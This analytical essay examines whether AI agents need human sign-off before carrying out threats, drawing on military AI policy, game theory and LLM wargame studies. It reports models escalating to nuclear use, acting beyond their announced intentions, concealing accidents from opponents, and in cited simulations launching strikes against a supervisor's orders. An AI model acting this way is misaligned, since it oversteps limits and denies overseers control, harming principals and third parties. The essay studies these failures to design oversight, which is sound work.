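The UK Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it considered them outdated. By June, officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates. Al Carns, speaking as armed forces minister, suggested that exceptional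 circumstances might require removing the human, although the government continued to deny that it intended to build weapons that kill without human control.

Britain has not announced that it is dropping the requirement. After the Geneva conference in November, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons with context-appropriate human involvement. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that he also said humans must be involved in using weapons that detect, select and engage targets. Both statements are compatible with allowing a weapon to choose its own target, as long as a person decided to launch it.

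Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, note that Britain's new government has committed further to its plans for military AI. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, a piece for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticizes the ministry for failing to record harm to civilians. Without such records, it would be hard to tell whether removing the human had made targeting worse.

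### The Geneva talks

No treaty requires a human to approve an attack. On 21 November 2026, member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular types of weapons, agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

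*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International, reports that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. A group of government experts will work on the text and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution the month before.

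Even the strictest of these proposals differs from a sign-off requirement. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under the ban, a commander could not make such a weapon legal by approving each attack in advance, unless that approval meant the weapon no longer counted as autonomous. The restrictions on other weapons might include human approval, but the experts have yet to decide.

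All of the weapons rules also cover far more than coercion. Armies mostly use force to stop an enemy from doing something, such as firing a missile, which is denial under the earlier definition. A general rule about human approval therefore has to work for interceptors and artillery as well as for reprisals. Many of the objections to such rules concern the non-coercive uses.

### Speed and jamming

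The argument from speed is that a weapon that has to act within seconds will fail if a person needs minutes to approve it. In its targeting doctrine, the Pentagon gives speed as one reason US forces might need full autonomy, and expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

The volume of attacks is a weaker reason against requiring sign-off than it first appears. Singer notes that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every four minutes on average. If 50 officers shared the approvals equally, each would have about seven a day, which leaves time to think about each one. However, the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn, a witness at the September hearing, warned that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control.

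Delay is harder to solve by adding people. Later in the same war, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before US drones found them. Singer cites a military analysis that called it a "90-second war". An officer who takes five minutes to approve a strike on a launcher will often be too late, however many colleagues can help. The Ukrainian interceptors described earlier have even less time.

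But a strike that destroys a launcher before it fires is denial. Punishment can usually wait, because the act that provoked it has already happened. If the firm's reviewer takes until Monday to decide about the partner, the firm can still cut the partner's access then. A brief freeze like the bank's could cover exceptions, such as a debtor who is moving money out of reach.

Nuclear retaliation may be another exception, but only when leaders fear that an incoming strike will destroy their weapons or kill them before they can respond. Singer writes that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a strike and choose a response. Hypersonic gliders, which steer around sensors and defences, could reduce that to less than ten. Horowitz argues that states confident of being able to strike back are less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. On his account, submarines that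 can survive a first strike would do more than a pledge to keep the decision in human hands.

A drone can't receive approval if jamming has cut its radio link. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. A strict sign-off requirement would stop these drones from attacking, so an enemy could disable them by blocking the signal. This serious military disadvantage explains much of the pressure to relax the rules. A commander could approve a specific target before launch, but that does not help if the target moves or the drone finds a better one.

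Jamming is also a reason to be cautious about letting the drone decide. In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, and TecnoAndroid mentions Russian electronic interference with its autonomous systems as one possible explanation. If that is right, jamming that prevents a drone from contacting a human can also make its autonomous decisions less reliable.

The supply dispute has no real equivalent of jamming. If the firm's network fails on Friday evening, the agent can leave the partner's access on until it reaches someone by phone. The firm loses very little beyond a weekend of pressure on the partner.

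### Adversaries without the rule

Many governments are persuaded by the British official's argument that a side that waits for human approval may lose to an adversary that does not. The Pentagon's doctrine combines this argument with one about speed, and cites other countries' advances in AI as a reason US forces may need autonomous systems.

The argument for matching an enemy that skips sign-off works only where waiting causes a loss. An enemy's drones may well win more engagements if they fire without waiting for approval, and an army that ignored this would put its own soldiers at risk. But skipping approval gives an enemy no obvious military advantage when it punishes civilians, and a country that copied it would gain none either. A government can therefore accept the argument for interceptors and reject it for reprisals. A state might still want automatic reprisals to make its threats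 more credible, but that argument is about deterrence and would apply even if the other side required sign-off.

The claim that adversaries have no sign-off rule is partly a prediction. TecnoAndroid reports that Ukraine already uses Saker Scout drones that search for preset types of target without human confirmation, and that Russia reportedly uses its Lancet drones in a similar way. China's case is less clear, because Singer describes its military as wanting machines that follow orders from Beijing, which would be a reason to keep decisions with people at the top. US or British planners who assume that every rival has removed human sign-off may be wrong about China.

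If the problem is that only one side is restrained, the natural remedy is an agreement that restrains both. Most of the countries in Geneva wanted one, but the United States and Russia, two of the powers most concerned about each other's weapons, opposed making it binding. They would have had some reason to worry about cheating, because a missile strike looks the same from the outside whether or not an officer approved it. An inspector would need access to the attacker's own records to tell the difference.

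Firms face an easier version of this problem. A supplier might worry about looking lenient if its competitors let their agents punish customers automatically, but it can advertise that a person reviews every suspension, and some customers would prefer it for that reason. It can also put that promise in its contracts, and a customer who suspects that nobody reviewed a suspension can ask a court to order the firm to produce its records.

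## Why a faithful agent might carry out a threat its principal would not want

Human sign-off helps only with agents that would otherwise carry out threats their principals would drop. A faithful agent tries to do what its principal wants and can ask when it isn't sure, so it should not be one of these agents.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) explain in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* how such an agent could still go wrong. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any mental task) and conflicts far more destructive than a supply dispute, but their reasoning also applies to the firm's agent.

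### Conflict the principal would not have endorsed

Clifton and colleagues call a conflict unendorsed if the principal, on reflection, would not have endorsed it at the time of deploying the agent. Suppose the owner deploys the agent in March and makes the head of sales the reviewer. By October the head of sales has been arguing with the partner for months and gladly approves cutting off its access. The conflict is unendorsed if the owner would have been appalled by it in March, but a test based on the reviewer's wishes in October would miss this.

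A conflict counts as endorsed if the principal wanted it all along, however harmful it is. Human sign-off won't prevent such a conflict, because a reviewer who shares the principal's wishes will approve it. Clifton and colleagues set these cases aside because the problem lies in people's motives, not in the agent's design.

The argument takes the form of a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show which failures must combine to cause an accident. Two things must go wrong before faithful agents enter a conflict with each other that their principals would not endorse. First, an agent must lack an ability it needs to avoid the conflict, or misunderstand what its principal wants. Second, consultation must fail to prevent the conflict, perhaps because the agent never asks its principal.

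The agent could misjudge how bad a particular conflict would be. In the earlier payoffs, cutting the partner's access lowers the firm's payoff by 2. An agent that expects the news to make other partners more cooperative might value that effect at 3 and conclude that the firm would gain 1 overall. But the owner may know that the other partners will never hear about it, in which case the agent would be trying to help the firm by doing something the owner would forbid.

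The agent could also misunderstand how its principal would want to bargain. The owner might want to get advice before the firm commits to anything it can't withdraw. An agent that doesn't know this could immediately make a binding threat that the owner would have wanted to think about for a week.

Sign-off does nothing to correct these misunderstandings. It gives a human a chance to catch them before they do any harm.

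The requirement also covers unfaithful agents, but they may try to get around it. Clifton and colleagues describe one way training could produce such an agent. If a developer trains several agents together and keeps whichever scores highest, an agent can win by raising its own score or by lowering the others', so the process may favour agents that want to harm their counterparts. The developer could remove this incentive by not making the agents compete for reward, which would help even if the agents turned out unfaithful in other ways.

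### Six ways that consultation can fail

A faithful agent has good reason to check with its principal before starting a conflict, especially one it can't undo. Clifton and colleagues list six reasons why this might not be enough. The principal may be absent, there may be no time to ask, or the agent may wrongly think it doesn't need to. A rule requiring human authorization deals fairly well with those three. It helps much less if the principal's values have become corrupted, if the principal has deliberately handed over the whole decision, or if an earlier design choice has made conflict the rational option.

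When a principal can't be reached, an agent without a sign-off rule has to guess what the principal would want, and even a faithful agent can guess wrong. If sign-off is required, silence counts as refusal, so the partner keeps its access while the principal is in hospital or on a long flight. The requirement also blocks punishments the absent principal would have wanted, so a principal who expects to be away for long should name a deputy.

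The rule works the same way when events move too fast for a person to follow. Two agents could exchange a demand, a refusal and several rounds of retaliation in a few seconds, and a sign-off requirement would make the firm's agent stop and wait after the refusal. But the requirement restrains only the firm. If the partner's agent has no such rule, it could cancel the firm's other contracts while the head of sales is still reading the request.

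An agent can also be too confident to ask. Suppose it has read two years of emails in which the owner complains about the partner, and it concludes that the owner is 99 per cent likely to approve. Asking would seem to waste the owner's time. An instruction to ask when unsure wouldn't help, but a rule that it must always ask first would apply however confident it was.

This works only if the agent can't ignore the rule. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which AI models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. A model that disobeys a command could also disobey a written instruction to get approval, so the firm would do better to build the approval requirement into its ordering system, which would then reject any suspension without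 a code that only the reviewer has.

Corrupted values are harder to deal with because a human approves the threat when the agent asks. Someone might have manipulated the head of sales, or months of hostile negotiation might have made punishing the partner seem more important than selling parts. A sign-off requirement alone would send the question to the wrong person. A reviewer who sees the dispute only through the agent's account could have their judgment distorted in a similar way. The firm could ask the reviewer to apply criteria that the owner wrote down in March, or add a second reviewer who has not dealt with the partner.

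A principal might also give up the decision on purpose, because a threat is more believable if no human can call it off. A principal who wants this won't adopt a sign-off requirement, or will switch it off when it gets in the way. The requirement could then prevent a conflict the principal doesn't endorse only if the principal couldn't waive it, for instance because a regulator or a contract with the partner imposed it.

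Finally, the agent's design may have made carrying out a threat the least bad option by the time a person reviews it. Suppose the firm set up its agent with a bond that costs the firm 3 whenever the agent lets a threat lapse. On Friday the reviewer must choose between cutting the access, which gives the firm a payoff of −2, and leaving it on, which gives −3. A reviewer who looks only at these payoffs will approve the cut, even though the owner would never have agreed to the bond after thinking it through.

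Sign-off on Friday comes too late to fix this. The firm could instead require sign-off when the agent first proposes the bond, because setting up a penalty for not punishing someone is a step towards punishing them. Clifton and colleagues likewise recommend research on how to stop faithful AI systems from locking in bad commitments early.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The fault tree shows how a faithful agent could carry out an unwanted threat, but not how often this would happen. Most of the evidence on how AI agents handle threats comes from simulated international crises in which the players are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents.

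In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a race for minerals, a test of an alliance and a threat to overthrow the government.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

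Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games (all but one) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their starting positions.

According to Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), the figures led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. But the figures count games, and they include a game even if one model crossed the threshold only once. Payne lists 28 choices of tactical nuclear use or something more severe before the last turn of a game, out of roughly 650 choices overall. If both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent. Some of those choices were threats to destroy cities, which rank above tactical use on the scale even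 though no weapon is fired.

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent backed down on the next turn after only 77 of them (27 per cent). In the other cases, the model that made the threat had to decide whether to carry it out. A sign-off requirement would give that decision to a reviewer.

The models handled that decision differently. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats but often did not carry them out, so a reviewer would have had little to stop. Claude made only 34, but 60 to 70 per cent of its actions in the middle and upper parts of the scale went further than it had announced. If Claude had been acting for a principal who had agreed to its announcements, that principal would not have agreed to what it did in those cases.

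GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. On the last turn of the race for minerals, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". A firm that tested its agent only on open-ended negotiations could therefore misjudge what the agent would do under a deadline.

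The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. A simpler experiment in Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolates it better. Pairs of models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. Attacking a peaceful opponent was the best outcome for the attacker, but both did better under peace than under mutual attack. When the models didn't know how many rounds there would be, 65 per cent of 80 games ended in an attack. When they knew there would be exactly ten, all 80 did. Letting the models message each other, with the length again unknown, reduced the share from 65 to 42.5 per cent.

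One of Payne's games pitted Claude against itself. Each side treated the other's announcements as highly credible, which might have made both more careful. Payne reports that they reached nuclear use on turn 4 and that the game ended on turn 7. Turn 4 may have been only the first nuclear signalling, because the same table lists nuclear use on turn 6 for GPT-5.2 against itself, a game that never went beyond signalling. Either way, one of the Claude players chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 5. It had just described the situation as an extremely dangerous spiral, but it feared that backing down would invite challenges from rivals everywhere.

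The simulation also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level action with a more severe one. Only the side that had the accident could see that it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent about one. Payne suggests that the models may have thought ambiguity served them better. A human reviewing the next move might have decided to contact the opponent and explain the accident.

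### Earlier wargames and comparisons with people

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put eight copies of an AI model in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios. Every model escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant decline in escalation over the two weeks.

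In the simulations, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. Eight countries take many actions in two weeks, so even at this low rate GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation in the scenario that began without any attack. Rare harmful actions would add up in the same way for a firm whose agent deals with thousands of customers.

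The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions, chose nuclear action about 7 per cent of the time. It once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." The difference suggests that this training can greatly reduce extreme actions, although a company would not normally sell a model without it.

A much larger test of recent models had less alarming results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

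GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's games. The tests differ too much to compare their percentages directly, but what the models were asked to do probably explains part of the contrast. Payne's models had to win a contest over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation. A single recommendation can't show what a model would do if the other side refused. A model that recommends a threat might be bluffing, or might carry it out if it had another turn.

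The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and in the crisis scenarios all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. They also cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A firm therefore learns little by asking its agent once whether it would cut off a partner.

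None of this shows whether a person would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or just state the team's decisions. The models also failed to reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and personal preferences, which matters if a firm hopes its agent will decide as the firm's owner would.

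That wargame had only two moves, which leaves little room for a threat, a refusal and a decision about what to do next. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used a more suitable format, with four simulations of real crises that ran over several rounds. It also compared its six models with human results. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, and Payne's games had no human players.

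Researchers also disagree about why models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models learned from books and articles on international relations that cover how conflicts grow more than how they end. Payne thinks GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games may come from training on human ratings, which rewards harmless-sounding answers, and that deadline pressure can overcome this restraint. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own wargame with AI players, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows yet. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict whether the same behavior would appear in a dispute about machine parts.

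### What the simulations leave out

The largest gap is that these games have no principal. Payne's models played national leaders, so they had nobody whose wishes they could check or misunderstand. The agents in Rivera and colleagues' simulations also acted without human oversight. Carrying out a threat in these games may have been a bad decision, but it can't have been one that the agent's principal would have refused.

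The rules of Payne's games also rewarded escalation. A model that chose a milder action than its opponent usually lost territory, and territory decided the winner. Payne told the players in one scenario that success required decisive nuclear action, and in another that all options must be considered. A model that used nuclear weapons under those instructions may have been following them faithfully. The incentives differ in the supply dispute, because the firm loses a customer if it carries out its threat.

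It is hard to say whether a deployed agent would be more restrained. A business agent has less reason to treat every refusal as a threat to its survival. But the training that discourages a model from recommending nuclear strikes might not discourage it from suspending an account, which is routine in most businesses. Companies also give their agents their own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that any of these could change a model's behavior. Their results apply to particular model versions, which companies replace often.

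A better test would give the agent a principal with known preferences and let it ask the principal a question. The agent would make a threat, the other side would refuse, and the researchers would count how often the agent carried out a punishment that the principal would have rejected. They could vary the deadline, how hard it was to ask, and how clearly the principal had stated its wishes.

The firm could run a version of this test itself. For a few months, the agent would negotiate as usual, but after each refusal it would only record what it would have done. The owner would then mark the punishments they would have allowed. If the owner would have allowed only 5 of 30 proposed suspensions, the firm would have good reason to require sign-off. If the owner would have allowed all 30, requiring sign-off would mostly cause delay, at least until someone changed the agent or its instructions.

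## How approval rates change the number of executed threats

If an owner would have allowed only 5 of 30 proposed suspensions, a sign-off requirement would prevent the other 25, provided the firm's partners went on behaving as before. But partners that know about the rule may refuse more often, and each refusal leads to another request for the reviewer.

The warranted approval rate, *w*, is how often the reviewer approves when the target has defied the threat. The mistaken approval rate, *m*, is how often the reviewer approves when the agent wrongly believes the target has defied it. An agent that needs no approval acts as if both rates were 1. The numbers in the examples below are hypothetical.

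### Partners with different amounts to lose

Suppose the firm threatens 100 partners with the same demand. Yielding costs each partner 5, as in the earlier payoffs. The harm from losing access, *H*, varies evenly from 0, for a partner that can easily buy elsewhere, to 20, for one that would have to close a factory. Each partner knows its own *H* and the approval rate, but the firm can't tell the partners apart. For now, the agent never mistakes an acceptance for a refusal, and nothing happens to a partner if the reviewer says no.

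A partner that refuses loses *w* × *H* on average, so it refuses when that is less than 5. Ellsberg made the same comparison in his 1959 lectures and used the term "critical risk" for the probability of punishment above which a victim should give in. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* illustrates it with a bank teller whom a robber threatened with a glass of acid. If the teller would lose 20 by handing over the money and 100 from the acid, the critical risk is one in five. For the firm's partners it is 5/*H*, which is the earlier threshold of one half for a partner that would lose 10, and one quarter for one that would lose 20.

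If the agent needs no approval, the 25 partners with *H* below 5 refuse, and the agent cuts them all off. If the reviewer approves half the requests, the 50 partners with *H* below 10 refuse, and the reviewer approves cutting off 25 of them. The number cut off is the same at any approval rate *w* from 0.25 to 1, because the share of partners that refuse is 5/(20*w*), and multiplying that by *w* gives a quarter.

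| *w* | Partners that refuse | Executed threats | Average harm per threat | Firm's average gain per threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.625 | 3.25 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 25% | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 25% | 2.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 1.00 | −0.20 |

Below 0.25 every partner already refuses, so a lower approval rate does reduce the number of executed threats.

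The harm per threat doubles when the approval rate *w* falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the agent cuts off the same number of partners. At *w* = 1, refusal is always punished, so only partners with little to lose refuse, and those cut off lose 2.5 on average. At *w* = 0.5, partners that would lose up to 10 also refuse, which raises the average loss among those cut off to 5.

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) makes a similar assumption about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In its model, each side's cost of nuclear war is equally likely to be any amount up to some maximum, and the other side can't observe it. The chance that a leader would never concede is the cost of conceding divided by that maximum, which corresponds to the 5/20 above. This uncertainty matters in both cases. A firm that knew each partner's *H* would threaten only the partners that would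 yield, and would never have to carry out a threat.

### Making threats unprofitable

The last column of the table shows how sign-off can still reduce executed threats. The firm gains 5 from each partner that yields and loses 2 for each partner it cuts off. A threat that the reviewer blocks costs the firm nothing in this example. The firm's average gain per threat is therefore 4.5 − 1.25/*w*, which falls to zero when *w* is about 0.28. Below that rate the firm does better to make no threats, so the agent has none to execute. The rule works here by discouraging threats, because when the reviewer blocks more punishments, more partners refuse to yield.

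This only works if whoever decides to make threats takes the reviewer into account. An agent that threatens partners out of habit, or because its developer rewarded it for sounding firm, would still produce refusals and requests.

A firm is also unlikely to go from threatening everyone to threatening nobody at a single approval rate. Suppose each threat also loses the firm some goodwill, and that this loss varies evenly from 0 to 3.25 between disputes. With no reviewer, the firm makes a threat in all of 100 disputes and executes 25. At *w* = 0.5, it makes a threat in only 62 and executes about 15. But the total harm to partners rises from 62.5 to about 77, because the partners that now refuse have more to lose. Total harm is lower than it was without a reviewer only if the approval rate is below about 0.38. A principal who cares about the damage and not just the number of punishments should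 therefore be wary of a reviewer who approves about half the time.

A penalty for bluffing discourages threats further. If letting a threat lapse lowers the firm's payoff by 2 through lost respect, threats stop being worthwhile at *w* = 0.35 instead of 0.28. If the penalty is greater than 2, a reviewer who considers only the current dispute would rather carry out the threat, as with the bond described earlier.

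### If the harm is not spread evenly

The exact cancellation depends on the even spread of *H*. The table below gives the share of threats that the agent executes. It adds a group of partners that would all lose between 8 and 12, and a group in which half would lose 2 and half would lose 20.

| *w* | *H* evenly from 0 to 20 | *H* evenly from 8 to 12 | *H* is 2 or 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 50% |
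| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Partners that would lose between 8 and 12 if cut off all yield when punishment is certain, so an agent without a reviewer never punishes them. If a reviewer approves half the requests, half of these partners refuse, and the agent cuts off half of those, or 25 in every 100 partners in this group. The sign-off requirement therefore leads to executed threats against them, unless the firm stops threatening them.

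The opposite happens when punishment would make half the partners lose 2 and the other half lose 20. Those that would lose 2 always refuse, because they would lose more by yielding than by being punished. Those that would lose 20 yield unless *w* drops below 0.25. Above that threshold, the approval rate changes nobody's decision, so a reviewer who approves half the requests halves the number of punishments.

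Sign-off therefore reduces executions per threat most when many targets would refuse anyway, perhaps because their boards have already voted or they can buy elsewhere. It does worst when most targets are only just frightened enough to give in. A firm could get a rough idea of which case applies from its past disputes. If the same few customers refuse every time, a reviewer will probably help.

### Threats that leave something to chance

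Threats that may or may not be carried out have a long history in nuclear strategy. Dixit and colleagues describe brinkmanship as a way to scale down a threat that is too big to use. A leader who can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can instead create a risk of one. The risk has to be high enough to make the opponent comply and low enough for the threatener to tolerate. In the supply dispute, the lower limit is the critical risk, 5/*H*.

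However, brinkmanship requires a risk that the threatener can't simply remove. Dixit and colleagues describe brinkmanship as a deliberate loss of control, because a leader who stayed free to choose would not take the disastrous step. A reviewer does stay free to choose, and one who considers only the current dispute will always refuse, which makes *w* zero. A rate of 0.5 is possible if anger or concern for the firm's reputation sometimes leads the reviewer to approve, and the partner has to guess when that will happen.

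*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models a conventional war that might turn nuclear by accident. In this model, the added risk can increase or decrease what a state must spend on conventional forces to deter an attack, depending on the circumstances.

### When the agent can be wrong

In 1998 the US Defense Department discovered intruders in its computer networks, blamed Iraq, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses the case to introduce a model in which a defender can't be sure who attacked it, or whether anyone did.

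The firm's agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it reports a refusal 90 per cent of the time when the partner refused, and 20 per cent of the time when the partner accepted, perhaps because the acceptance went to the wrong inbox. Every partner is worse off by 10 if it loses access and by 5 if it accepts the terms.

A partner that refuses now loses its access with probability 0.9*w*, and one that accepts loses it with probability 0.2*m*. Accepting is better only if it lowers the expected harm by more than 5, that is, if (0.9*w* − 0.2*m*) × 10 is above 5.

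| Reviewer | Expected harm after refusing | Expected harm after accepting | Difference | Partner's choice | Executed threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | Accepts | 20% |
| Approves nearly everything (*w* = *m* = 0.95) | 8.55 | 1.9 | 6.65 | Accepts | 19% |
| Screens out errors (*w* = 0.95, *m* = 0.2) | 8.55 | 0.4 | 8.15 | Accepts | 4% |
| Reluctant (*w* = 0.5, *m* = 0.1) | 4.5 | 0.2 | 4.3 | Refuses | 45% |

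The reviewer who screens out errors makes the threat more effective than it is without a reviewer. Partners that refuse become slightly less likely to be cut off, but partners that accept become much less likely to be, so partners have more to gain by accepting. The agent also cuts off only 4 partners in 100, compared with 20 without a reviewer. In both cases, all the partners it cuts off had accepted the terms.

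The reluctant reviewer is at least as good at telling true reports from false ones, approving five times as many of the true reports as of the false ones. But this reviewer approves so few requests that the partner refuses, and the agent carries out 45 per cent of its threats. A firm that foresaw this would expect to lose 0.9 per threat and wouldn't make any, so none would be carried out. If the firm doesn't adjust, the same reviewer could lead to the most executed threats.

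Screening helps only if the agent makes enough mistakes. If the agent wrongly reported a refusal in just 2 per cent of cases, the difference would be 8.8 without a reviewer and about 8.5 with the reviewer who screens out errors. The threat would be slightly weaker with that reviewer, who would also reject some true reports. In the original example, a reviewer who never approved a false report could reject up to 22 per cent of the true ones without weakening the threat.

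If *H* again varies evenly from 0 to 20 and the agent still makes mistakes, the share of executed threats is 0.25 + 0.2*m*, as long as 0.9*w* − 0.2*m* is at least 0.25. As in the case without mistakes, this share doesn't depend on the warranted approval rate. It varies only with the share of mistakes that get past the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Executed threats | Average harm per threat | Firm's average gain per threat |
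|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 2.89 | 2.31 |
| Approves nearly everything | 44% | 2.84 | 2.24 |
| Screens out errors | 29% | 1.17 | 2.89 |
| Reluctant | 27% | 1.65 | 1.55 |

The reluctant reviewer lets slightly fewer threats be executed than the reviewer who screens out errors, but the partners suffer more harm and the firm earns much less. Both the firm and its partners do better with the screening reviewer than with no reviewer. This is a strong argument for sign-off, but it depends on reviewers catching four out of five of the agent's mistakes. Reviewers who follow the agent's recommendation without checking would be closer to the second row, where almost nothing changes.

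### Threats and assurances

Schelling's point that every threat needs an assurance applies to the example with mistakes, where 0.9*w* measures the threat and 0.2*m* measures how often the assurance fails.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that scholars have concentrated on threats and neglected assurances. They cite Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister, who complained to UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s that Iraq had no guarantee against attack whether or not it met their demands. They also ran a survey experiment in which Americans read about a hypothetical confrontation with China. People were more willing to accept China's demands when it made both a credible threat and a credible assurance. Describing China as more powerful made its threats more credible and its assurances less so, while a history of restraint made its assurances more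 credible.

The survey measured the public's reactions to an imagined crisis, and a company's board may reason differently. Its assurances also concerned whether China would deliberately attack or demand more after getting its way, whereas a false report breaks an assurance by accident. Dixit and colleagues say any threat carries two risks, that the opponent will defy it and that an accident like this will happen. During the Cuban crisis, for example, a Soviet commander shot down an American U-2 plane after reading his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. A human reviewer can guard against deliberate punishment as well as accidents by refusing to let the agent punish a partner that has accepted or use the same threat to demand more.

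*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, describes an "assurance dilemma" in which what a coercer does to make its threats more credible and severe also undermines its assurances. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don’t*, an article on the same theory, adds that even a very credible and severe threat can fail for this reason. The firm would face this dilemma if it told its agent to treat every vague reply as a refusal. Suppose the agent then caught 99 per cent of real refusals but wrongly reported 40 per cent of acceptances as refusals. Without a reviewer, the difference between refusing and accepting would fall from 7.0 to 5.9, so partners would have less reason to give in even though the agent would punish refusals more reliably.

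### A reviewer who knows that most partners accept

The examples treat *w* and *m* as fixed, but a sensible reviewer would consider how likely each report is to be true. Suppose 90 of 100 partners accept. The agent reports 9 of the 10 real refusals and also 18 false ones, so two thirds of the requests concern partners that had accepted. If the threat worked so well that every partner accepted, every request would be a mistake. A reviewer who knew this would reject them all, and partners could then refuse without the threat being carried out.

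Baliga and colleagues study this problem with a defender who decides whether to retaliate only after seeing the evidence. As in the example above, deterrence in their model depends on how much attacking raises the attacker's chance of being punished. They prove that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because it makes the defender more confident in each report and makes peaceful behavior safer. Their proof supports the result for the reviewer who screens out errors, and it doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the example.

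But other improvements in evidence can backfire. In one of their examples, the United States gets an alarm after three quarters of North Korean cyberattacks, but also a quarter of the time when there was no attack. It retaliates only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that North Korea attacked. North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of the alarms. Then American analysts learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they find in a quarter of its attacks. An alarm without the code is now less convincing, and the United States retaliates after only a third of such alarms. North Korea responds by attacking a third of the time instead of a quarter.

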